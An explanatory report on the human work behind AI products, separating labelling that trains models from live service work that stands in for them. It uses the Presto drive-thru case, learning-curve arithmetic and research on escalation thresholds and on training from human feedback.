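# Human labour behind AI products: whether fast-growing firms add trainers or improve their models

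## How people train an AI product, check it or do its work

Many products sold as artificial intelligence (AI) rely on human work as well as software. Some people label examples with the correct answers, which engineers use to train a model, the part of the software that turns an input into a prediction. Others check the model's output, or do the task themselves when the model can't. Companies hire these workers directly, through outsourcing firms, or through online platforms that split the work into tasks lasting a few seconds or minutes.

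For anyone judging an AI company, the purpose of this work matters more than its amount. Human work that improves the model may let the company serve later customers with fewer workers, while work done in place of the model tends to grow with the number of customers. Companies that rely on either kind of work can grow quickly, and they may describe their workers in the same terms.

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold fast-food chains a voice system named Presto Voice that took drive-thru orders. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, describes how the first version built on Presto's own technology worked. Speech recognition software turned the driver's words into text, a worker in a country such as the Philippines or India read the text and entered the order, and the system spoke a confirmation to the driver.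 A later version could enter some orders by itself. Workers still stood ready to "review, validate and correct orders if necessary", according to Presto's *Form 10-Q*, its report to investors for the last quarter of 2023.

Suppose a drive-through customer orders two cheeseburgers without onions, but the software enters them with onions. A remote worker corrects the order before the kitchen starts cooking. The worker has served the customer, but has also trained the software only if its developer later uses the correction to improve it. Neither the customer nor the worker is likely to know whether that happens.

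### From a labelled example to a working model

Supervised learning, the standard way to turn human answers into a model, starts with examples and labels. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a label as the "answer" or "result" portion of an example. In one of the glossary's tables, the example is a 15-year-old house with three bedrooms and two bathrooms, and the label is its price, $345,000. At a drive-thru, the example would be the driver's words and the label would be the correct order.

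During training, the model makes a prediction for each labelled example. The training program measures how far the predictions are from the labels, which engineers call the loss, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss. It makes one adjustment after each batch of examples, so 1,000 examples in batches of 50 give 20 adjustments per pass through the data, and training usually takes many passes. When the loss stops falling, engineers can use the model on new, unlabelled examples, a stage Google's glossary calls inference. In an ordinary system, the weights stay fixed during inference, even if people correct the model's mistakes, until engineers train it again.

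Corrections teach a model more than confirmations do, and confirming a prediction that the model is already nearly certain of teaches it almost nothing. In logistic regression, one of the simplest models that predict a probability, the push that a label exerts on the model's raw score equals the gap between the label (1 for spam, 0 for not spam) and the predicted probability. If a spam filter gives an email a 72% chance of being spam, a person who confirms that it is spam supplies a push of 0.28. A person who corrects the filter supplies a push of 0.72 in the opposite direction, about two and a half times as strong. If the filter had been 99% sure and right, the confirmation would have supplied a push of 0.01.

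Users can also produce labels through their actions, according to Google PAIR, a Google group that publishes guidance on designing AI products. For example, a shopper who searches for "sneakers" and clicks on a photo has roughly labelled that photo, without being paid.

Language models also use two other kinds of human input. In a demonstration, a person writes the answer the model should give, which serves as the label for the question. In a rating, a person scores the model's answer or picks the better of two. Engineers use the ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer. They then use its scores to train the main model further through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores highly. IBM's *What is human-in-the-loop?* recommends this approach for tasks whose goals are complex or hard to specify. It also requires fewer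 human ratings, because the reward model can score vast numbers of answers that no person has read. A trainer, or annotator, is anyone whose labels, corrections, ratings or demonstrations engineers use in these ways.

### One phrase for several jobs

Companies often use the phrase "human in the loop" for all of these roles. Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a short definition from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, applies it to people who guide a system, correct its errors or make its final decisions. IBM's page also applies it to workers who label images before a model exists. Presto used it for the agents who entered and corrected drivers' orders. In its quarterly report, Presto called the approach common in the AI industry and introduced it with a reference to machine learning, so an investor could easily have taken the agents for trainers. A reader can tell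 from the phrase that people are involved somewhere, but not whether the product would work without them.

In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) offer more exact terms for this work, based on a study of online workers and AI companies in France. They sort the work into three roles according to where it falls in building and running an AI system.

Preparation, the work done before a model is built, includes producing and annotating data. For example, people record themselves asking a virtual assistant about the weather in five different ways, or circle the tomatoes in photographs of salads. More detailed labels cost more. At the time of the study, a simple category for an image cost one or two cents, a rectangle around an object less than ten cents, and an outline that assigned every pixel to an object a few dollars.

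Verification comes after a working model has produced output. One transcriber spent six months listening to recordings of people talking to a virtual assistant, most of them between 3 and 15 seconds long. She checked the assistant's transcripts against the recordings and corrected them. She also tagged sounds or events that might explain why the assistant had processed one sentence correctly but not another.

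In impersonation, people do work that the model is supposed to do, either replacing the algorithm entirely or handling the part it can't manage. The founders of Julie Desk, a French company that sold an email assistant for scheduling meetings, answered every request by hand for eight months before they had an algorithm. Google Duplex, a telephone assistant that booked restaurant tables, relied on people for up to a quarter of its calls in May 2019. Tubaro and colleagues attribute some of this to cost. Computing hardware, data scientists and good labels are expensive, and a company under pressure may find it cheaper to divide the task into small pieces and pay people to do them.

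They use "impersonation" broadly, for open arrangements as well as secret ones. They cite Amazon, which openly named its Mechanical Turk platform after an eighteenth-century chess machine that hid a human player. In ordinary English, though, impersonation implies deceit, so the word fits best where a customer or investor believes that a machine does the task. When a company discloses that its software hands difficult cases to people, "escalation" is a fairer name.

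### The Wizard of Oz method

Julie Desk's first eight months resemble a much older research method. In *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, Kelley (2018) recalls inventing the name around 1980 for his doctoral work at Johns Hopkins University. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden experimenter acts as a computer program that doesn't exist yet, so researchers can watch how people would use it. Participants in Kelley's study typed requests in everyday English to what they took to be a calendar program, while Kelley sat behind a curtain and interpreted the requests as they arrived.

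He also used what people typed in the sessions to extend the program's dictionary and rules of syntax, so that he had to step in less and less. After 16 trials the dictionary and rules had almost stopped growing, and the program recognised more than 90% of what people typed. Kelley attributes much of this to the narrow task, because people managing a calendar use a limited range of language. The result is weak evidence of how quickly a program could learn to handle open conversation.

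The program in Kelley's study matched keywords and phrases, and it improved because a researcher watched it fail and rewrote it, not through supervised learning in the modern sense. Julie Desk's founders describe something similar. After months of answering emails, they knew the recurring patterns in scheduling, and they worked with data scientists to turn those patterns into code. Doing a program's job by hand can therefore help improve it even when nobody labels anything, as long as somebody studies the work and changes the software.

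A Wizard of Oz study differs from impersonation in how it ends. The experiment is short and produces a design, and Kelley expects the researcher to tell participants about the hidden person afterwards if they didn't already know. A start-up that answers paying customers by hand can learn just as much. But if it never tells them and has no date in mind for stopping, it is using the study's concealment without the rest of the method.

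### Improving the next model or serving the present customer

Checking an AI product's output can help engineers improve the product or give a client the corrected output it needs. Tubaro and colleagues class both kinds of work as verification. The transcriber corrected the assistant's mistakes after users had finished speaking to it, and understood that engineers would use her corrections to prevent similar mistakes. African workers on IsAHit, a Paris-based platform, worked for French clients, correcting text that scanning software had extracted from documents. A firm digitising its invoices needs the corrected text whether or not the scanning software ever improves.

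The transcriber was doing training data collection, which is human work that improves a later version of the model. Correcting a client's invoices is live service work, because without it the customer's current request would come out wrong or not at all. The table compares the two kinds of work on five points.

| | Training data collection | Live service work |
|---|---|---|
| When people do it | Before launch, or at any time after a request | Between a request and its completion |
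| What it covers | A sample of cases | Every case, or every case that the software hands over |
| How fast it must be | Days or weeks will often do | As fast as the customer expects, which at a drive-thru means seconds |
| What it produces | Labelled examples, ratings or demonstrations | A finished order, reply or document |
| What breaks if the workers stop tonight | Next month's model | Today's output |

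A sample of cases is enough for training because a model applies what it learns from them to others. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, suggests letting 1% of all email through a spam filter unfiltered and using it as clean training data. It considers ten thousand examples enough to measure how well a filter performs. Live service work can't be limited to a sample, because every driver who orders lunch has to be served.

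The last of the five points is the hardest for a company to evade, because it doesn't depend on what the company calls its workers. The SEC found that the first version of Presto's own technology could not process orders without human support. If the remote agents had all gone home one evening, restaurant staff would have had to take the orders. Users of the virtual assistant would have noticed nothing the night the French transcribers stopped work, though they might have noticed months later, when the assistant failed to keep up with new names and slang. Most products fall somewhere between these cases. If the software handles most requests correctly, losing the workers increases errors but doesn't stop the service, and the size of that increase is a fair measure of how much service the workers were providing.

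The same act can serve a customer and train the AI. The worker who removes the onions completes the driver's order and, with the same few keystrokes, produces a label that matches the driver's words to the correct order. Tubaro and colleagues make the same observation about Google Duplex, where the calls that people handled also gradually helped train the assistant. Because of this overlap, a company can plausibly claim to be "training the AI" even when its workers spend all day serving customers, and a headcount can't show which kind of work they do.

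Live help can also hinder training, according to Gee Lefevre, who became Presto's interim chief executive in February 2024. In *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, an article in the trade magazine Restaurant Business, Lefevre argued that remote agents had stepped in too often, which kept the software from handling the unusual orders that would have improved it. Presto's new version had no remote agents and passed an order to restaurant staff when it got stuck.

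The strength of this argument depends on how the software learns. In supervised learning, a worker's answer to an unusual order labels the kind of case the model gets wrong, so intervention should help if someone saves the answer. It does harm if the worker takes over before the model has produced anything, because then nobody finds out whether the model would have got the order right. It also does harm if the model learns from the results of its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning. Lefevre also had a financial reason to want fewer agents, since Presto was close to running out of money. He said the new version performed "significantly higher" than the old one but declined to give figures.

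### When a live correction becomes training

The onion correction can improve a later model only if Presto's system records it and the record matches the input that the model received. Engineers then have to use the record in retraining, and the company has to put the retrained model into service.

Recording means keeping the driver's words together with the correct order. A restaurant's till already stores the final order for the accounts, but a model can't learn to get from the words to the order without a record of what drivers said. Keeping the model's wrong answers as well helps engineers see which kinds of order it fails on.

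Matching recordings with the right menu can be difficult because menus change. Suppose "a number four" meant a chicken meal in May, and the restaurant renumbered its menu in June. If engineers combine May's recordings with June's menu, the label becomes wrong, even though the worker got the order right. Google's guide warns about this kind of error. It calls any gap between how a model performs in training and how it performs in use "training-serving skew", and recommends that engineers save the inputs exactly as they stood when the model made its prediction, then train on those. The guide reports that YouTube's home page improved significantly in quality after switching to this practice.

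Records also fail to match when the worker has information that the model didn't receive. For example, speech recognition software might drop the word "without", so that the order-taking model receives the text "two cheeseburgers, onions". A worker who listens to the audio will take the onions off. If engineers train the order-taking model on that pair, it will learn to leave out onions when the text includes them. The correction is sound, but it belongs in the training data of the speech recogniser, where the error occurred. In the first version of Presto's own system, agents entered orders from the displayed text, so they at least had the same input that an order-taking model would have had.

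Even a clean record of a correction may never reach the model customers use, because it can be filtered out or used to train a version that is never released. GitHub, whose Copilot tool suggests edits to programmers as they write code, says it has used language models to grade its training samples and remove the ambiguous or uninformative ones. It also trains dozens of candidate models a month, tests each one offline, with its own staff and in live experiments with users, and releases the one that does best.

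These losses multiply. If a company records 80% of its workers' corrections, three quarters of those records match what the model received, and engineers keep half of the matching ones, then 3,000 of every 10,000 corrections reach training. Customers benefit from these only once a model trained on them goes live.

Some products collect users' reactions, train the model on them and release the new version to users. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it does this with its coding model, Composer. Software on the programmer's computer turns interactions with the model into a training signal, data pipelines carry the signal into training, and a new version can go out about every five hours. For Tab, the feature that suggests code as a programmer types, Cursor reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Speed matters because the training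 method needs reactions to suggestions from the current version, and reactions to an older version lose their value.

Cursor's customers supply its data by accepting or rejecting suggestions as they work, so Cursor needs no paid trainer between them and the model. Frequent releases don't prove that the model is improving, because a new version can be worse than the last. Google's guide recommends testing a model on data gathered after its training data ends, which better indicates how it will perform in use.

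### Three hard cases

An employee photographs a restaurant receipt at lunch, and an expense app reads the amount. At six that evening, a reviewer in another country checks the amount against the photograph and corrects it. If the corrected figure goes into the company's books, the reviewer has completed the employee's request. That makes it live service work, even though nobody was waiting and the delay makes it look like training. The delay was acceptable because the accounts were promised for the next morning, whereas a drive-thru has to serve a customer who is waiting in a car. If the app had already sent its own figure to the accounts, and the correction went only into a set of labelled receipts, the same work would have been collecting training data. The distinction depends on whether the customer ever receives the corrected figure.

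In the second case, a person approves every output. In a 2016 account quoted by Tubaro and colleagues, Julie Desk's software did 80% of the work correctly and people corrected the remaining 20%, but operators approved every reply before it went to a client. This approval is live service work, because every reply needs it and replies stop if the operators stop. The automation rate, the share of tasks completed without human involvement, was therefore zero, even though the software was usually right.

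An approver contributes less as the software improves. At Julie Desk, without the approval step, the errors in about a fifth of the work would have gone through. If the software were right 99% of the time, the operator would press the button just as often but catch far fewer errors. Aron Lindberg, who teaches information systems at the Stevens Institute of Technology, told the technology news site IT Brew (2026) that a person placed at the end of a highly automated process can feel "pro forma". Such approvals are also poor training data. Most of them confirm what the model already predicted with confidence, and by the same arithmetic as for the spam filter, those labels barely change it. An operator who has stopped reading makes the data worse, because each wrong reply that slips through is recorded as correct.

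A correction that a company stores but never uses for training does not change the model's weights, so the worker who made it did only live service work, whatever the company hopes to do with it later. Databricks, a data software company, says in a blog post on human-in-the-loop systems that every correction teaches the model. It also warns in the same post against feedback "left in disconnected review workflows", which is more accurate than the claim about every correction. A company could still train on stored corrections later, but this becomes less likely as menus, prices and products change and old records stop matching the inputs that a current model receives.

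Engineers can also use an archive of corrections without training a model on it. They can set the corrections aside as a test, run several candidate models on them and release the one that makes the fewest mistakes. Customers then get a better model than if the engineers had chosen one without testing.

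## What theory predicts about human work as a system learns

The human work behind an AI product depends on how many tasks the company handles, how many of them need a person, how long the person takes, and how much time goes into training. An identity puts these together:

H = V × h × m + T

Total human time in a month is H = V × h × m + T, where V is the number of tasks, h is the share of tasks that need a person, m is the average time a person spends on each of those tasks, and T is the time spent collecting training data. The first term, V × h × m, is live service work. Dividing it by V gives human minutes per task, h × m. The automation rate is 1 − h. If a correction both serves a customer and trains a model, its minutes count only in the first term.

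The identity holds for every company, whether or not its model improves. Predicting anything from it also requires a claim about how h and m change as V grows.

### Two firms that both hire

Suppose two firms each handle 100,000 tasks a month. At both firms, people step in on 60% of tasks and spend five minutes on each of those. That averages 3 human minutes per task, or 5,000 hours of live service work a month at each firm. Both firms then grow to 400,000 tasks a month, with the same mix of tasks and the same error rate.

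At the first firm, the model improves until only 20% of tasks need a person. Human minutes per task fall from 3 to 1, and live service work rises to 6,667 hours. At the second firm, the model does not improve, so human minutes per task stay at 3 and live service work rises to 20,000 hours. If each worker works 160 hours a month, the first firm goes from about 31 workers to 42, and the second from 31 to 125.

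Both firms hire people, but only the first firm's system learns. The first firm could also spend up to 13,333 hours a month collecting training data without using more human time than the second, so a firm can have a large team of trainers while its system learns.

Human minutes per task can also fall because m falls. The second firm could get down to 1 minute without changing its model by giving its workers better screens that cut each intervention from five minutes to 100 seconds.

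Automation can also raise m. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer support system that finishes some sessions by itself and hands uncertain steps to an operator. It automated 45% of sessions, but operators' working time per customer fell by only 39%, from 227 seconds to 139, with no significant change in quality. If each customer had one session, the sessions that still needed an operator took about 253 seconds on average, up from 227 before automation, probably because the system finished the easy ones.

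In a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, human intervention made up for the AI's technical limits but took more time, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). It was much less effective once the customer had become upset. A firm that lowers h by bringing in a person later may therefore reduce quality.

### How quickly models learn from labels

A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training examples. On many tasks it follows a power law, in which error is proportional to the number of examples raised to the power −b. Each tenfold increase in examples then cuts the error by the same proportion, and a larger b means a steeper curve.

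*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) was an early, broad measurement of how error falls as training data grows. The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, trained models on increasingly large subsets of big datasets, looked for the best model at each size, and tested them all on the same held-out examples. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones usually fell between 0.07 and 0.35, with about 0.13 for translation, 0.30 for speech recognition and 0.31 for naming the object in an image. Better model designs lowered the whole error curve but didn't make it steeper.

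The power law covered only the middle of the curve. With too few examples, the models did no better than guessing. With enough examples, Hestness and colleagues expected the error to stop falling, because some examples are ambiguous or mislabelled, but they had seen this only on toy problems.

Newer work on robots gives a wider range of exponents. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on different numbers of demonstrations and measured how often it failed. For putting a peg into a hole, the exponent was 0.72 with 10 millimetres of clearance and 0.19 with 4 millimetres. Ten times the demonstrations would remove about 81% of failures with the loose hole but only 35% with the tight one. On another task the exponent was as low as 0.06. How fast a company's human share falls may depend as much on how precise the work must be as on how many labels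 the company collects.

When scaling exponents are small, late improvements take much more data. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates that a driving model already trained on 8,192 hours of driving would need about 4,000 more hours to cut the error in its predicted path by 1%, and about 29,000 more to cut it by 3%.

Researchers disagree about what sets the exponent, but the more common view is that the data does. In support of this view, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the exponents of small language models from two statistical properties of their training text, without fitting any parameters. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that generic mechanisms fix the exponents, and that different data change only the height of the curve. If the first view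 is right, a firm can speed up its learning by choosing better examples to label. If the second is right, better examples give it a head start but don't speed up its learning afterwards.

Some learning curves don't fit this pattern. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) found in *LCDB 1.1* that about 14% of the curves in their database were significantly ill-behaved, meaning that more data sometimes made the model worse, or that improvement sped up where it should have slowed down.

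### From a learning curve to a payroll

Applying a learning curve to staffing means assuming that the share of tasks needing a person is proportional to the number of labels raised to the power −b. If a system escalated exactly the cases it would get wrong, the human share would equal the model's error rate, and this assumption would follow directly from the error curve.

If every task yields a label, ten times the tasks bring ten times the labels. With b = 0.3, that multiplies the human share by 10^−0.3, or about 0.5, so live service work grows fivefold. In general, live service work is proportional to V^(1−b), where V is task volume, so it falls with growth only if b exceeds 1. None of the exponents above is that high.

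Many companies get fewer labels than this. If a person sees a task only when the system escalates it, then only escalated tasks yield labels, and the supply grows more slowly as the model improves. The number of labels is then proportional to V × h, and substituting this into the assumption gives:

h ∝ (V × h)^−b

h^(1+b) ∝ V^−b

h ∝ V^(−b/(1+b))

With b = 0.3, the exponent shrinks to 0.23, and tenfold growth leaves 0.59 of the original human share. Live service work rises to 5.9 times its original level. It is now proportional to V^(1/(1+b)), which rises with V for any positive b. Under these assumptions, a growing firm cannot shrink its service staff, however steep its learning curve.

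| b | Measured for | Service work after tenfold growth, every task labelled | Service work after tenfold growth, only escalated tasks labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Low end of the range in Hestness and colleagues | 8.5 times | 8.6 times |
| 0.13 | Translation | 7.4 times | 7.7 times |
| 0.30 | Speech recognition | 5.0 times | 5.9 times |
| 0.72 | Simulated robot, loose peg | 1.9 times | 3.8 times |
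| 1.00 | No task above | Unchanged | 3.2 times |

By this arithmetic, the first of the two firms did unusually well. With b = 0.3 and a label from every task, growing from 100,000 to 400,000 tasks would cut human minutes per task from 3 to about 2, and live service work would rise to about 13,200 hours. Reaching 1 minute would require a b of 0.79 or an improvement from a source other than the firm's own labels, such as a stronger base model bought from another company.

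Both derivations hold the error rate, the mix of tasks and m constant. They also assume that all labels are equally useful, that the same fraction of them reaches training, and that the human share has no minimum. If one task in twenty will always need a person, perhaps because the customer insists on one, service work eventually grows in proportion to volume.

They also assume that the stock of labels grows in proportion to monthly volume. That is roughly true of a firm that keeps its old labels and grows at a steady percentage rate. If its volume levels off, the stock keeps growing, so the human share and total service work both fall, however small b is. A firm can therefore learn for years while its staff grows, and need fewer people only once its volume stops rising.

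The largest extrapolation is from laboratory results to a working product. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out, in discussing robots, that existing scaling laws mostly describe training before release. They don't directly describe a deployed system that keeps learning from new cases.

### One model at two thresholds

A company can change h without changing its model, because the company decides which cases go to a person. The usual method is selective prediction. The model gives each case a confidence score, and the system answers only if the score reaches a set threshold. Researchers call the share of cases the system answers "coverage" and the error rate among those answers "selective risk". If people handle all the remaining cases and nobody checks the system's answers, coverage is the automation rate.

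Suppose a company runs one model on 1,000 cases. At a strict threshold, the model handles 300 of them and gets 3 wrong, an error rate of 1%. At a looser threshold, it handles 700 and gets 35 wrong, or 5%. The automation rate rises from 30% to 70%, and the company needs people for 300 cases instead of 700, even though the model has not improved. The model gets 32 of the 400 additional cases wrong, an error rate of 8%, compared with 5% across all 700.

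*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measured the same trade-off on a real image classifier. At three thresholds, the same network answered 33% of images with an error rate of 0.8%, 67% with 2.9%, and 83% with 5.0%. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. The network was wrong on about 14% of the images it answered at the third threshold but not at the second.

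A higher automation rate is thus poor evidence of learning unless the error rate has stayed the same. This caution applies to Presto, which changed its own threshold. Even at a constant error rate, automation can rise without any improvement in the model. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a system in which one AI component answered questions about financial reports and another scored the answers. Experts checked a sample of answers, and a statistical procedure used their verdicts to find release rules that would keep errors below 5%. As the experts checked more answers, average automation rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, while errors among released answers stayed near 1.2%. Neither AI component changed, so a company in this position has learned only which answers it can trust.

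This checking belongs in T, although it trains nothing, and the system's own records can't replace it. Cho and Sun prove that logs may show how often answers pass the automatic check without showing whether the answers are right. The number of checks needed depends on how close the system's true error rate is to the permitted limit. In the simplest case, with one rule and no errors found, 59 checked answers can show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. When the true rate is close to the limit, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of checks.

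### When to hand a case to a person

To minimise cost, a model should escalate a case to a human when its confidence falls below a threshold that depends on the costs of labour and of errors. Suppose escalating a case costs $1 in labour and an uncorrected error costs $4. If the model is 75% sure of its answer, acting on it has an expected error cost of $1, the same as escalating. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that escalating is cheaper whenever the probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of labour cost to error cost. If labour falls to 50 cents, the threshold rises to 87.5%, so a company that finds cheaper workers should automate less, even if its model is just as good.

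The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate and the system acts on it consistently. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was, and let them act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. Neither size nor model family explained the differences. A company that replaces one model with another could see its automation rate jump for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Training can correct this. When they fine-tuned a model to explicitly compare the costs, it followed the rule almost perfectly.

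In practice, confidence scores also put some cases in the wrong order. A perfect score would rank every case the model gets right above every case it gets wrong, so a model with 80% accuracy could handle 80% of cases without error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap between real and perfect ranking to several sources, including ambiguous cases, a weak model, poor ranking and limited test data. A company can rescale the scores so that answers marked "90% sure" are right nine times in ten, but this seldom changes the ranking, so it does little to close the gap. Better ranking lets a company automate more cases at the same error rate, even if the model's answers stay the same. That counts as learning under the definition used here, because part of the machine has improved.

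Selective prediction depends only on the model's confidence. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed learning to defer, which also accounts for how well the person would do. In ordinary rejection, training applies a fixed penalty to each case the model hands to a person. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the person's error on the case. The two methods are equivalent if the person does equally well on every case.

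Their example is a system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The system may have low confidence on melanomas without pigment, but it should still answer if the doctor is even worse at spotting them. It should defer to the doctor more often on diseases where it is less accurate than the doctor. A change in h may therefore reflect a change in the workers. A company that replaces experienced staff with novices could rightly raise its automation rate without changing its model.

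Staffing levels also affect how much work is automated. When Lykouris and Weng wrote *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024), Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or 4 million posts per reviewer. They argue that the threshold for sending a post to review should move with the queue, because each post added to a long queue delays the others. Automation would then rise on busy days and fall on quiet ones without any change in the model.

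### Rare cases and new markets

The last cases to automate are often rare ones. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a long list of patterns, ranked from most to least common. The pattern at rank k has frequency proportional to k^−α, where α is greater than 1, and a model can learn a pattern only after it appears in the data. After D examples, the model has usually seen the patterns that occur more than about once in D cases, which are those down to about rank D^(1/α). The patterns it hasn't seen make up a share of cases proportional to D^(−(α−1)/α).

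In this account b equals (α−1)/α, which is always below 1 and approaches 0 as rare patterns make up more of the work. If this account fits a company's tasks, growth can never reduce total service work through labels alone. For example, if one drive-thru order in 10,000 uses a particular odd phrase, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 10,000 labelled orders contains it.

The account also suggests that the slower derivation can be too pessimistic. If a system escalated every pattern it hadn't learned, workers would label exactly the cases it needed, and labels for the rest would add nothing. The human share would then fall as fast as if people labelled every task, to 0.50 after tenfold growth instead of 0.59. This depends on the system detecting which patterns it hasn't learned.

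More varied data improves a model more than additional data of the same kind. *Physical AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which a robot's success in unfamiliar places roughly followed a power law in the number of environments and objects it had trained on. The benefit of extra demonstrations levelled off. A thousand more orders from a company's existing restaurants may therefore improve its model less than a few hundred from a new chain.

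But entering a new market first raises the human share. Suppose a company handles 100,000 tasks a month in its home market, and 20% need a person. It then enters a second market of the same size, where 60% of tasks need a person. Its overall human share doubles to 40%, though the model performs as well at home as before. Even if the home share then falls to 15%, the overall share is still 37.5%. Dropping difficult customers can also lower the overall share without any learning. Separate figures for each market avoid mistaking either change for a change in the model.

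New markets also make confidence scores less reliable, because a model can assign high confidence to wrong answers when cases differ from its training data. Rabanser and Papernot treat this as a separate source of error. Borovkov and colleagues describe a customer support system with a safeguard against such changes. When monitoring shows a problem with one kind of request, the company turns off automation for that kind, and operators go back to approving or correcting the model's suggestions. Engineers then retrain the model on this feedback. The human share of work on those requests jumps, but the added work supplies data that may bring it down again.

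### The cases nobody labels

A company that labels only escalated cases will not find or label its model's confident mistakes unless customers complain. At the looser threshold in the earlier example, people see 300 of the 1,000 cases, and the 35 errors are all among the other 700. Retraining on the escalated cases alone could improve the model on cases where its confidence is already low without correcting the 35 errors.

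Lykouris and Weng call this selective sampling. Their algorithm sends some posts to reviewers mainly to get labels, even when the benefit to the post alone wouldn't justify a review. It picks posts of types it is still unsure how to classify and moves them ahead of others, but keeps no more than one waiting at a time so that learning doesn't crowd out ordinary review. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a related problem in which the language model stays fixed and the only thing the system learns is when to call an expert. That system also receives delayed feedback, and only on the cases it hands over.

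A random audit is simpler. With the looser threshold, the model handles 70,000 of 100,000 monthly tasks by itself. Reviewing 1% of those, or 700 cases, should turn up about 35 errors, which is enough to notice if the error rate doubles. Correcting the errors also provides new labels that escalation can't supply. The audit adds to T, so a company that works to improve its model may employ more people at first than one that doesn't.

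### Why a firm may stop short of full automation

With b = 0.3, the company must increase its total number of labels about tenfold each time it halves the human share, and each halving saves half as much work as the one before. Suppose a company handles 100,000 tasks a month, 40% of them need a person for five minutes, and its model has learned from 100,000 labels. Each new label takes a trainer one minute. To cut the human share to 20%, the company needs 900,000 more labels, or 15,000 hours of work. That saves 1,667 hours a month, so the company recovers the training time in nine months. Going from 20% to 10% takes another 9 million labels, or 150,000 hours, and saves 833 hours a month, so recovering the time would take 15 years.

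A company with ten times as many tasks would recover the second investment in 18 months. Larger firms therefore have a stronger incentive to automate, even when their models learn at the same rate. Free labels from live service work also strengthen the incentive.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for the whole US economy. It combines measured learning curves for image recognition with wage data and a survey of 3,778 experts, covering 420 visual tasks. For a single firm, automation was worth its cost for work that made up about 11% of the wages paid for those tasks, and most of the savings came from automating part of a task. The share was much larger when a supplier could spread the development cost over every firm with the same task.

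Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest choice in the long run, as well as a stage on the way to full automation. Their conclusion is convincing as long as the learning curve doesn't change. But a better base model lowers the whole curve, and a company that buys one doesn't have to pay for millions of labels of its own. The cheapest share of human work may therefore fall from one year to the next.

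Once few tasks need a person, a company may also save little by reducing human work further. The robotaxi firm Cruise gave this reason for not trying to cut its remote assistance much further. If a company stops reducing its human share at that point, its live service work grows in proportion to its tasks, as it does at the firm whose model never improved. Researchers can distinguish the two only with figures from earlier years, when the first company's human share was still falling.

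## Experiments on what models gain from human labels and corrections

Experiments that vary the human input and then measure the model show that some labels are much more useful than others. Some of these differences depend on how carefully people wrote the labels, and others on whether people supplied them where the model was making mistakes. A learning curve doesn't show these differences because it treats every label as equally useful.

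### Forty contractors and a smaller model

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and could continue almost any text, but it often didn't do what users asked. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues tested how far a small group of trainers could change that in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). OpenAI hired 40 contractors after a screening test, and they wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000. A reward model trained on the rankings then scored answers to another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The team called the resulting models InstructGPT.

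The contractors then compared answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

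Human labels from public collections helped much less. The team also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two big public collections of language tasks. Against a baseline trained only on the contractors' demonstrations, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons, while the FLAN and T0 models won 30% and 27%. Public collections lean towards question answering and classification, which made up less than a fifth of OpenAI's customers' requests. Almost half of the requests were for the model to write something.

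These figures measure preferences, mostly those of the people who had trained the model. But contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the trainers weren't just rewarding their own habits. A more serious limit is that nobody had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, which left the first labels unusually large room for improvement. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what the first 46,000 prompts contributed, but provides little evidence of what another 46,000 would add.

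### A thousand careful examples

*LIMA* (2023), short for "Less Is More for Alignment", tested whether so many labels were needed. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of 2,000 examples. One set came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites on many subjects, and another from wikiHow, where nearly all prompts are how-to questions. Both had excellent answers, but the more varied Stack Exchange set produced a significantly better model. Filtering the Stack Exchange examples for better answers also improved the model. Adding more examples without improving their quality or variety brought no clear gain.

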